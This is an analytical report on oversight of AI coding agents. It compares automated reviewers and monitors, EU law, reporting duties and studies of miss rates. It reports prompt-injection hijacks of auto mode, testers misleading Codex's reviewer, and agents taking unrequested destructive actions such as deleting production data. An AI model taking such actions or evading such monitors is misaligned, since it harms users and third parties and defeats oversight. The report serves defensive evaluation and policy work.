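| Who sets the policy | Anthropic writes the instructions and default rules; users and administrators can adjust the rules | Apollo supplies defaults; the employer's administrators can change and lock them | OpenAI |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and some facts about the repository | Tool calls and parts of the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning | The conversation, the agent's reasoning and its tool use; for serious cases, outside records too |
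| When it acts | Before an action runs | Before an action runs, and periodically during the session | After each turn, or when the agent condenses its history |
| Who sees the findings | The agent gets the reason for a block; the user takes over after repeated blocks | The developer and the employer's security team | OpenAI's security, training and alignment staff |

OpenAI handles outside customers differently. For some uses of its most capable models, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's human reviewers do not routinely receive these cases.

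Auto mode withholds the agent's reasoning from its reviewer, while OpenAI's monitor examines that reasoning. The two choices suit different purposes. The agent's explanation might persuade a reviewer deciding whether to approve or block one command, but an investigator looking for deception needs to know what the agent was trying to do. Anthropic regards the methods as complementary. A check on actions can catch an agent that hides its intentions, and a check on reasoning can catch one whose actions still look harmless.

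### Shared blind spots

In auto mode, a Claude model reviews an agent that usually runs on another Claude model. Codex uses OpenAI's models in the same way. If similar training has led both models to classify a risky command as routine, the agent will propose it and the reviewer will approve it.

A reviewer's score on a general test can overstate how well it will catch a particular agent's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent proposes ten dangerous actions in a month, and its reviewer missed one dangerous action in ten on a general test. That result suggests that one action will get through. But the ten actions are not a random sample, because the agent failed to recognise any of them as dangerous. A reviewer with the same blind spots might miss five. Reviewers should therefore be tested on the mistakes of the agent they will supervise.

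Apollo makes this objection from experience, having found GPT models overly suspicious and Claude models sometimes too trusting of their own reasoning. Watcher lets a company choose reviewing models from different makers. Nadella similarly argues that no model should verify its own work, but accepts that a second model can't remove every risk. Apollo sells the remedy it recommends and gives no measurements of the pattern it describes. The remedy is also incomplete. In Apollo's own example, Google's Gemini does the quick first check and a Claude model makes the fuller assessment, so for a company using Claude Code, the hardest cases would go back to a model from the agent's own family.

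The best reply is that many of an agent's mistakes come from its situation. An agent deep in a task faces an obstacle, and its context holds a long history of its own reasoning and perhaps a hostile web page. Auto mode's reviewer has no task to finish and receives none of that text. Anthropic's comparison supports this, since the reviewer did worse when it could read the agent's explanations. OpenAI has another reason to use its own models, since the most capable model available may be the best at spotting trouble. Its staff have said they also run other monitors, including older models, over the same sessions.

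A reviewer model from a different company is not guaranteed to be independent either. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and the models may have learned the same bad behavior from it.

The reply is convincing for errors that come from the agent's context, but weaker for misjudgements of what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The agent had presumably read the same words the same way. Testing models from several makers on the same set of real mistakes would show whether another maker's reviewer reads them differently. Neither Anthropic nor Apollo reports such a comparison, so a company choosing a second maker's reviewer today is relying on a plausible argument and Apollo's experience.

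## The view that outside bodies should set and enforce the rules

Developers, employers and vendors make all the choices described so far. The people whose records a leaked password exposes have no part in these choices and usually don't know that a coding agent was involved. Supporters of outside rules conclude that lawmakers, regulators or standards bodies should set minimum requirements that neither vendors nor developers can waive.

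### The case for outside rules

A contractor might let an agent read every file on a laptop to save the hour it would take to write a narrower profile. If a client's database password then leaks, the client and its customers suffer most of the loss. Economists call such a loss an externality. Even honest, well-informed people tend to accept too much risk when others would bear most of the loss.

The harm can also spread. In the preamble to the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of software and connected devices, lawmakers argue that even a product that seems unimportant can give an attacker a way into a network and from there into other systems. The Shai-Hulud worm spread from developer to developer in roughly this way.

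According to the same preamble, buyers lack the information to choose secure products. Buyers of coding agents have this problem. OpenAI's documents give different impressions of what Codex can read, and Anthropic has changed the mode Claude Code starts in. Buyers who can't tell which tool is safer have no reason to pay more for it, and a maker that tightens its defaults may get only complaints about failed builds. Large companies can run their own tests, and researchers sometimes compare products, but a published comparison usually covers one flaw at one moment.

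Makers also disagree about what counts as a flaw, as their replies to GhostApproval showed. As long as each maker decides which attacks its product should resist, its security record partly reflects that decision.

These arguments support giving outsiders a say, but they don't show what the rules should be. For example, a law that made contractors pay for their clients' losses would address the externality without any official deciding how a sandbox should work.

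### Which coding agents EU law covers

The Cyber Resilience Act is the binding law that applies most directly to coding agents. It covers manufacturers, meaning anyone who markets software or hardware under their own name in the EU as part of a business, even if they charge nothing or are based outside Europe. A developer who only uses a coding agent has no duties under it. Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since September 11, 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. The security requirements for the products themselves apply from December 11, 2027.

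Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026, explains that the Act covers software that users download or install and run on their own systems, but usually not software that runs remotely. The harness of Claude Code or Codex, installed on a laptop, is software of the first kind. The guidance is not legally binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

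The Act probably covers the model even though it runs on a server. The Act extends to remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and a harness can do very little without its model. Coverage is less clear when a harness relies on another company's model, because the Act excludes cloud services that someone else designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility.

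A coding agent that runs entirely on the vendor's machines and that developers use through a browser may therefore fall outside the Act, although a separate EU law, NIS 2, covers the security of larger cloud providers. A vendor that offers the same agent in both forms could face two sets of rules.

A free, open-source harness is not necessarily exempt either. The Act treats free software as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services, so a free harness that leads people to buy model subscriptions would probably count. A hobbyist who publishes a harness and earns nothing from it is outside the law. Foundations and similar bodies that sustain free software for commercial use, which the Act calls stewards, have lighter duties. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, stewards must report incidents to the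 extent that they are involved in developing the product.

### What the Act would require

None of the Act's security requirements mentions coding agents, but several bear on the defaults described earlier:

| Requirement from December 2027 | How coding agents compare now | What a maker could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A secure configuration by default | Claude Code's sandbox is off by default; Codex's is on but allows broad reading | Whether an automated reviewer makes up for a missing sandbox |
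| Protection from unauthorised access | Agents inherit the access of the user's account | Whether inherited access is unauthorised |
| Processing only the data necessary for the product's intended purpose | Commands can often read nearly the whole disk | How broadly the maker may define the purpose |
| Protection of stored data, for example by encryption | Claude Code stores transcripts as plain text | Whether file permissions are enough |
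| Records of relevant activity, including access to data, with an opt-out for the user | Claude Code's transcripts record its tool calls | How much detail the records need |

The rule on necessary data comes closest to least privilege but is also the easiest to interpret broadly. If a maker describes its product as a tool for fixing any problem in any codebase, almost any file could be relevant, though reading SSH keys and browser data would still be hard to justify.

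The manufacturer judges all of these points first, because the requirements apply based on its own risk assessment. But Orrick stresses that manufacturers may not base that assessment on their own tolerance for risk, their commercial strategy or their costs. They have to reach a level of security that an authority can check.

This could change disputes such as GhostApproval. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, regardless of the maker's threat model. A product must also be secure under reasonably foreseeable conditions, and the Act's definition of foreseeable use takes ordinary human behaviour into account. A maker could still argue that nobody should trust a stranger's folder. An authority could answer that such trust is clearly foreseeable, because researchers have warned makers for months that people click "trust" automatically.

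No authority can test that argument yet. Even after December 2027, products already on the market come under the security requirements only if the maker substantially modifies them. According to Orrick, a software update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its risks or affects its compliance. Makers of coding agents release updates frequently, and one as large as Claude Code's move to auto mode would probably count.

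National authorities will be able to demand a maker's documents and fine it up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One criterion for stricter checks before sale is whether a product mainly protects other systems, for example by detecting intrusions, so a tool that monitors a coding agent could face closer scrutiny than the agent itself.

The EU's AI Act adds less to the Cyber Resilience Act than one might expect. The two laws overlap where a product counts as a high-risk AI system. Such a product can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, but nothing in the Cyber Resilience Act classes coding agents as high-risk. The Commission may publish guidance on how the two laws fit together.

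### Official advice and voluntary standards

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. It recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, and human approval before any action where a mistake would have serious consequences. It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

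The agencies also want thorough logs that agents cannot alter. When Claude Code's sandbox is off, the agent's commands can change its transcripts. The agencies concede that logs of long sessions are huge and repetitive, so it is hard to find anything useful in them.

In their non-binding guidance, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out much professional use of coding agents, because a working laptop holds sensitive data. But the guidance is written for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and its examples involve agents that approve purchases or install patches, so the agencies may not have had an ordinary developer's laptop in mind.

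In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards that many organisations adopt voluntarily, launched an initiative on AI agents on February 17, 2026. The National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) suggests that the initiative may become the most consequential federal effort on autonomous AI so far. At first, NIST mainly asked for comments, which were due by March 9 on agent security and by April 2 on a concept paper about identifying and authorising agents. The law firm Pillsbury writes that the concept paper may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards could apply to agents. If the demonstration works, services might then be able to tell an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses.

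An older NIST framework, though not written with coding agents in mind, already covers developers' machines. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, it recommends monitoring privileged access on those machines and limiting source code access to those who need it. TechInformed also reports that the US National Security Agency published advice on MCP on May 20, 2026, which warns about unchecked trust between systems.

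The most specific advice comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and tells developers to block access to credential stores, SSH keys and the settings of cloud tools. It recommends temporary credentials for each task and a record of who approved each change and which tool and model version produced it. It also points out that listing a file for Git to ignore does not stop an agent from reading it.

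OWASP's advice would have prevented several of the leaks described earlier, but it leaves most of the work to developers and their employers. It also holds developers responsible for any AI-written code they accept. A supporter of outside rules might object that this leaves the problem with developers, who were already failing to solve it.

### Contracts and an institution's own rules

Voluntary advice can become binding when a buyer writes it into a contract. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks are not regulations but often influence procurement standards and what supervisors expect of companies. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, any organisation may set stricter cybersecurity terms for the products it buys or uses, and public buyers must take compliance with the Act into account. An EU country cannot, however, impose extra cybersecurity requirements on every coding agent sold there,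 because the Act sets one standard for the whole market.

A hospital could refuse to buy a coding agent that reads credential folders by default, or bar its software contractors from using one. A large hospital group might persuade the maker to change the product, but a single clinic probably couldn't, which is one reason to want a general law.

An institution can also make rules for its own people. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* is a help article, last updated on August 31, 2026, and still marked as an early release. It warns that Claude Code can reach protected university data on users' computers by default, and explains which controls a user can undo. If an administrator centrally forbids a path, Claude's file tools cannot open it and the user cannot override the ban. The sandbox's read rules are weaker because a user can override an administrator's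 ban by granting permission to read.

The settings are only advice until an administrator installs them. After that, they are stricter than a law in one respect, because a user cannot choose to break the rule and risk a fine. They work only on machines the university manages, so a student with a personal laptop and subscription can ignore them.

The main rules and recommendations differ as follows:

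| | Kind of rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a developer's laptop? | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Law | Makers who supply the EU market | Yes, through the installed product | Inspections and fines |
| The six agencies' guidance | Official advice | Nobody | In principle | It isn't |
| NIST's agent work | Voluntary standards, in preparation | Nobody directly | Probably, once finished | Through contracts and supervisors |
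| OWASP's guidance | Voluntary advice | Nobody | Yes, by design | It isn't |
| A buyer's security terms | Procurement condition | The supplier that signs | If the terms cover it | Loss of the contract, or a claim for damages |
| The University of Vermont's guidance | An institution's own advice or rule | Users of machines the university manages | Yes | Settings that users cannot change |

### Reporting a leaked database password

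Suppose a small software company in Dublin maintains a clinic's booking system, and a developer there asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the password to the clinic's patient database, and the password ends up on a stranger's server.

The agent's maker may have to report the leak, depending on the cause. If an attacker used prompt injection, the flaw may count as an "actively exploited vulnerability", which the Act defines as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Flaws that only researchers have demonstrated do not qualify, so GhostApproval would not have met the definition on the evidence that Wiz published.

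If the agent made a mistake and no attacker was involved, the maker may still have to report a "severe incident", which includes one that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive data. The report must state whether the maker suspects a malicious act, so the duty evidently covers some incidents without one. But the maker could argue that the agent worked as designed and that the developer approved the upload. That argument would be stronger for a command the developer had read than for a password the tool had saved without notifying them.

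The maker has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's page on the reporting duties, *Cyber Resilience Act*, the maker files once, through a single online platform. The report goes to the response team in the EU country where the maker has its main base and usually to ENISA at the same time. That team normally passes it to the teams in other affected countries. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notice for a severe incident.

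None of these deadlines starts until the maker knows. The Dublin company might notice the leak, change the password and tell nobody outside. It has no duty under the Act to report a flaw in someone else's product, but it may do so voluntarily. If it reports an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the national team must inform the maker without delay.

The maker also has to tell affected users how to protect themselves. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, point out that this duty has no strict deadline. It also covers only the product's users, here the developer and perhaps the Dublin company. The clinic and its patients don't use the coding agent, so the Act does little to warn them, even though their interests are the best argument for having it.

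Data-protection law partly fills this gap. If the leak exposed patients' records, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the Dublin company to tell the clinic without undue delay. The clinic then normally has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, and must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. US securities rules may also require a company listed on an American stock exchange to disclose the incident to investors if it is material, though the leak of a single password rarely would be.

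Reports to the authorities usually stay private, according to Werry and colleagues, so buyers learn little from them. From December 2027, makers will have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, which should make products somewhat easier to compare.

### Who may have to pay

A fine on the agent's maker would not compensate the clinic. The clinic's most direct claim is against the Dublin company, under their contract. The Dublin company could try to recover the money from the maker, but software vendors' terms often limit what a customer can claim, so a small contractor could end up paying for a fault in a much larger company's product.

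A revised EU directive on product liability will make some claims against software makers easier. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a maker can remain responsible after the sale if it still controls the product through updates. The maker can be liable for a defect that an update introduced or that a security update would have prevented. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

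The directive would probably not help the clinic, because only individuals can claim compensation under it. It covers losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed private data, so patients whose records leaked without further harm would also struggle to claim. They would have a better case under data-protection law.

Each of these claims depends on showing what the agent did. David Girvin of Sumo Logic, which sells software for analysing logs, told TechInformed that a company should be able to say what an agent did, "with which credential, and why". If the clinic finds the intrusion two months later, Claude Code may already have deleted the transcript, the best record of the cause.

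### Objections to outside rules

One objection is that products change faster than the rules that govern them. EU lawmakers adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, and its security requirements take effect more than three years later. Since the Act's adoption, coding agents have gone from suggesting lines of code to running unattended for hours. A law that had required a permission prompt before every command would now force people to use a safeguard they mostly click through.

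Lawmakers anticipated this and wrote requirements that set goals without prescribing a technology. "Secure by default" can apply to a sandbox, an automated reviewer or something nobody has built yet. Least privilege has remained good advice since 1975 for the same reason. The drawback is that a maker can't know today whether letting an agent read the whole disk will count as secure. The six agencies admit that the relevant standards are immature, but more detailed standards would again go out of date.

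The cost of compliance may also favour large firms. A maker needs a documented risk assessment, staff who can report an incident within 24 hours and, in most cases, at least five years of security support. These costs are not much lower for a small company. The maximum fine can also be much larger relative to a small company's turnover. It is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €600 million and 2.5% of turnover above that, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could in theory be fined more than seven times its turnover.

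Authorities must consider a company's size when they set a fine, and they may not fine the smallest firms for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act also provides for simpler paperwork and encourages governments to offer training and support. These concessions help, but a small maker still has to meet the same security requirements. That seems right if the aim is to protect third parties, who lose just as much when a leak comes from a start-up's product.

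Critics can also argue that the system rewards good paperwork over good security. Freshfields advises companies to record why they delayed fixing a vulnerability, so that they can defend the decision later. A maker with skilled lawyers could document its decisions persuasively while its product still reads every SSH key. Supporters can reply that cost and commercial strategy do not on their own justify leaving a known vulnerability open. Makers must also keep testing their products, and Orrick notes that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough. Whether these requirements work will depend on how often authorities test products themselves.

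The reporting system creates a risk because it gathers details attackers would like to read about flaws that makers may not have fixed yet. The Act lets a national team delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, and the early warning can leave out most technical details. The system also had a late start. On August 19, about three weeks before reporting became compulsory, SIQ's *Reminder* (2026), from a Slovenian testing company, noted that the final web address for filing reports was still unpublished. The Commission has until September 2028 to report on how well the platform works.

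## Do people or automated reviewers catch more dangerous actions?

A regulator deciding whether an automated reviewer counts as a secure default would need to know how many dangerous actions it stops and how many developers would stop without it. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which released it in August 2026 to explain why Claude Code would start in auto mode, and it favours the reviewer by a wide margin. But the same reviewer did much worse on harder cases in independent tests, and nobody has compared it with developers working on their own projects.

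### How developers treat permission prompts

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for permission prompts is hard to interpret on its own. If only one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer who refused every dangerous prompt and no others would approve 99.99% of prompts.

Many developers have turned off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Zhong and colleagues found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of their 290 reports of misused files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those 105, and prompts that did not show what a command would do were a factor in 31.

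*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked about seven types of action, 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share was highest for internet access and outside services (36%) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%). Developers who carefully review the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the results are a rough guide to what developers in general do.

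### The tester study

The most direct comparison comes from an experiment that Anthropic paid a research vendor to run. The vendor recruited 1,053 testers, told them only that it was a coding study, and had them work in an environment built for the experiment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

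The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
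| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, or six of 116. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the missed commands. Some commands were probably hard for both, so a person would catch fewer of auto mode's misses than the testers' overall catch rate suggests.

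Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. In Anthropic's study, they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and suggests that someone asked five times will read each request carefully, while someone asked 300 times will keep clicking. The decline fits that idea, but testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so fewer prompts would not be enough.

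### Would developers do better in their own code?

The testers had little reason to be careful. They weren't working in their own code, they knew someone was evaluating them, and they could assume that a test environment contained nothing valuable. A developer with a customer's database at stake might read more closely. Anthropic's article describes the participants as professional testers, but its chart labels them developers. The difference matters because someone who rarely uses a terminal can easily miss a dangerous command.

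The experiment may also have been easy for auto mode. The reviewer checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and a command inserted into an unrelated session is likely to conflict with that. Many of the actions in Anthropic's incident log, by contrast, looked like a natural next step in the task.

People can do much better than 13.6% when the request is clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who reviewed each action by hand blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

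In another of Yan's groups, a model chose which actions to refer to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants still approved 46% of them. If the model could have blocked actions itself, it would have stopped all seven, but also three that the tasks required. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might welcome an offer of travel insurance they had not asked for. Approving the deletion of a database is more clearly a mistake, so Yan's figures and Anthropic's measure somewhat different failures.

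Neither study observed working developers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that no earlier research had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests while working.

### What the makers report about their reviewers

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the tester study. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks, while the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. A reviewer needs to keep both low, since one that blocked every action would have had a miss rate of zero in the tester study.

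Anthropic, OpenAI (in the article by Trębacz and colleagues) and Apollo Research (in *Announcing Watcher Live*) have each published figures for their own products. Apollo's attacks on auto mode appear in Anthropic's August article.

| Reviewer and test cases | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real dangerous actions inside Anthropic (March 2026) | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
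| Auto mode: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out (March 2026) | 5.7% | As above |
| Auto mode: Apollo's synthetic attacks (reported August 2026) | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not reported |
| Codex's Auto-review: synthetic overeager actions (April 2026) | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Codex's Auto-review: synthetic prompt injections (April 2026) | 0.7% | As above |
| Watcher: synthetic high-severity actions | 7.1% | None of the clearly harmless actions |

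Readers can't use these figures to rank the products, because each maker used different cases and defined danger differently. To calculate its false alarm rate, OpenAI also treated every user-approved request as harmless, although users approve dangerous requests too.

The 17% figure is the most realistic because the agents had attempted those actions in real use. But it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes leaks that nobody noticed.

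Anthropic could lower the miss rate by accepting more interruptions. On its own, auto mode's fast first filter missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. Its August claim is about the average user, so both statements could be true.

Anthropic strengthened auto mode with help from attacks that Apollo had inserted into real coding sessions. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Starting from 12 misses per 100 attacks, that would leave about eight, so the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not studied.

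To evaluate Watcher, Apollo Research inserted failures into real sessions and relied largely on models to label how serious each one was, after checking the models' judgement against more than 100 steps that a researcher had labelled by hand. Apollo also used its own evaluations to choose Watcher's models and blocking thresholds, so the final scores probably overstate Watcher's performance somewhat. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that testers found ways to mislead the company's Auto-review into approving commands, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security.

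### Why most blocks are false alarms

Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work, so even a low false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than catches. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and that auto mode performs as it did in March. Among 10,000 actions, it would wrongly block 0.4% of the 9,999 harmless ones, or about 40. It would have an 83% chance of blocking the dangerous one. The expected share of false alarms among its blocks is therefore:

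40 ÷ (40 + 0.83) ≈ 98%

Over 100,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, auto mode would block about 408. Roughly 400 of those would be harmless, and auto mode would still let through one or two of the dangerous actions. Catching all ten would barely change the share of blocks that are false alarms, which would still be 40 in 41. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, at one in 1,000, that share would fall to about 83%.

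False alarms do little harm as long as the agent can find another route without help. They would be a bigger problem if a company sent every blocked action to a person. The reviewer would see about 48 harmless actions for each dangerous one, and would soon have the same reason to click "approve" as a developer facing ordinary prompts.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But by the same arithmetic, a false alarm rate of 0.4% gives a session of only 26 harmless actions a one-in-ten chance of at least one block. One Gusto engineer found the blocks sensible, but the 10% figure does not show that auto mode stopped anything dangerous.

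### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how serious each harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

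This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but the difference may not be due to auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and a second Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode for such changes. Flagged sessions are also not a random sample. If the safety systems were more likely to flag harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in auto mode even if the reviewer had prevented nothing.

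### Prompt injection

Anthropic paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models that ran in auto mode. Even with all permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so nearly all of the protection came from the models, and the reviewer had almost no successful attacks left to catch.

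The results for Codex are better evidence that permission controls help. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode. Some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, which Full Access removes and Auto-review keeps. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, so the figures may not apply to the current version.

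A result of zero in 720 is also weaker evidence than it appears. Ten attempts at each scenario will often end the same way, and zero successes in 72 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker can keep revising an attack until it works on the current one.

Willison accepted in August that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results. The first independent result came from the security researcher Rehberger, who published attacks on August 26. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that they hijacked Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four out of five runs. The samples were too small to estimate a general success rate, but they show that it is not zero. The Next Web's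 *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that Anthropic had not responded publicly.

### Independent tests on harder cases

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on tasks where the user's goal was clear but its exact target or risk was not. They scored 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones, partly because 93 of the 253 were edits inside the project, which it does not review. Among the 160 it did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose the tasks to be difficult. Their test also came before the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

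Reviewers also struggle when the danger is inside the program that a command runs. Willison describes a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a helper package that steals data. The command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness with 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a destructive tool. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Six existing systems, including auto mode, failed to stop the harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks. Systems that judged the text of a command tended to block both the dangerous command and its harmless twin, because the text was identical.

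Wu, Chen and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox first and judges what it did. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of the tasks and blocked only 1% of their harmless counterparts. The team also built the test on which Caper did best, and they ran Anthropic's auto mode with an OpenAI model as its judge. The result is therefore better evidence about judging commands by their text than about Anthropic's product.

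### Needless reading remains unmeasured

None of these tests measures how often people or automated reviewers stop a coding agent from reading a file it does not need. Auto mode and Watcher approve most reads automatically, so a needless read never counts as a miss. On Apollo Research's ten-point scale, opening a file of credentials without a reason normally scores 5, which is below Watcher's default blocking threshold of 6. Apollo's headline figures cover only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, so they normally exclude such reads.

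*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It offers a reviewer actions that a task does not require and records which ones the reviewer allows. Auto mode allowed 30% of them, weighted by potential harm, while four other systems running on the same model allowed between 8% and 11%. Auto mode also refused far fewer legitimate actions, at most 2.5% in a smaller comparison. However, the tasks involved banking, travel and office work rather than coding. The weighting also counts a needless read as 1 and an irreversible action affecting other people as 27, so needless reads contribute little to the 30%.

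Evidence about people is limited. Among Yan's participants who approved every action by hand, about a third let the assistant read bank transactions that the task did not require, and about a third let it read private messages. That is a poor record, but roughly two thirds refused. Approval prompts may still catch more needless reading than today's automated reviewers, simply because they ask a person to decide.

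### A study that would settle the matter

An independent group could recruit developers willing to take part while working on their own projects. It would randomly assign some to approve actions by hand, some to use an automated reviewer, and some to use an automated reviewer that refers the actions it blocks to them. It would analyze everyone in their original group, including those who later turned off the approval prompts, because turning them off is one way manual approval fails.

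The researchers would have to plant imitations that look dangerous but can do no damage, because real dangerous actions are too rare to wait for. Reliably distinguishing a miss rate of 12% from one of 7% takes about 535 dangerous actions in each group. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, each group would need more than five million actions. The researchers should base the imitations on mistakes that agents have made. They should also pair each one with a similar action that a reviewer should allow, as Wu, Chen and colleagues did, so that a reviewer gains nothing by blocking everything. Decoy credentials, which open nothing but record when a program reads or uses them, would let the researchers measure needless reading for the first time.

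Every maker's automated reviewer should be tested on the same cases, and the developers should judge which actions they had wanted after seeing the full effects. If the developers again block only one planted action in seven, permission prompts would be hard to defend as a general safeguard. If they block most of the actions that threaten their own data, there would be a good case for keeping prompts for those actions and leaving the rest to an automated reviewer.

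## Does a monitoring tool that reads everything lower the risk or add to it?

To detect when a coding agent opens a file it does not need, a monitor must track which files the agent opens. Many monitors also copy the files' contents, so a company that buys one to catch leaked passwords ends up storing those passwords in another place. Whether such a monitor is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it reads, where the copies go, and what else an intruder could do with its access.

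### Kinds of monitor, by what they can read

The simplest monitors read transcripts that the harness has already saved. AgentsView, a free program for browsing old sessions and adding up their cost, finds the transcript folders of 16 agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It copies the sessions into a database on the laptop and lets the developer search every message. According to its project page, *agentsview*, it sends out only a check for updates by default. A developer can run it in a container that has read-only access to the transcript folders and nothing else. Two optional features move sessions off the laptop. One publishes a session to GitHub Gist, and the other copies sessions to a database that a team shares.

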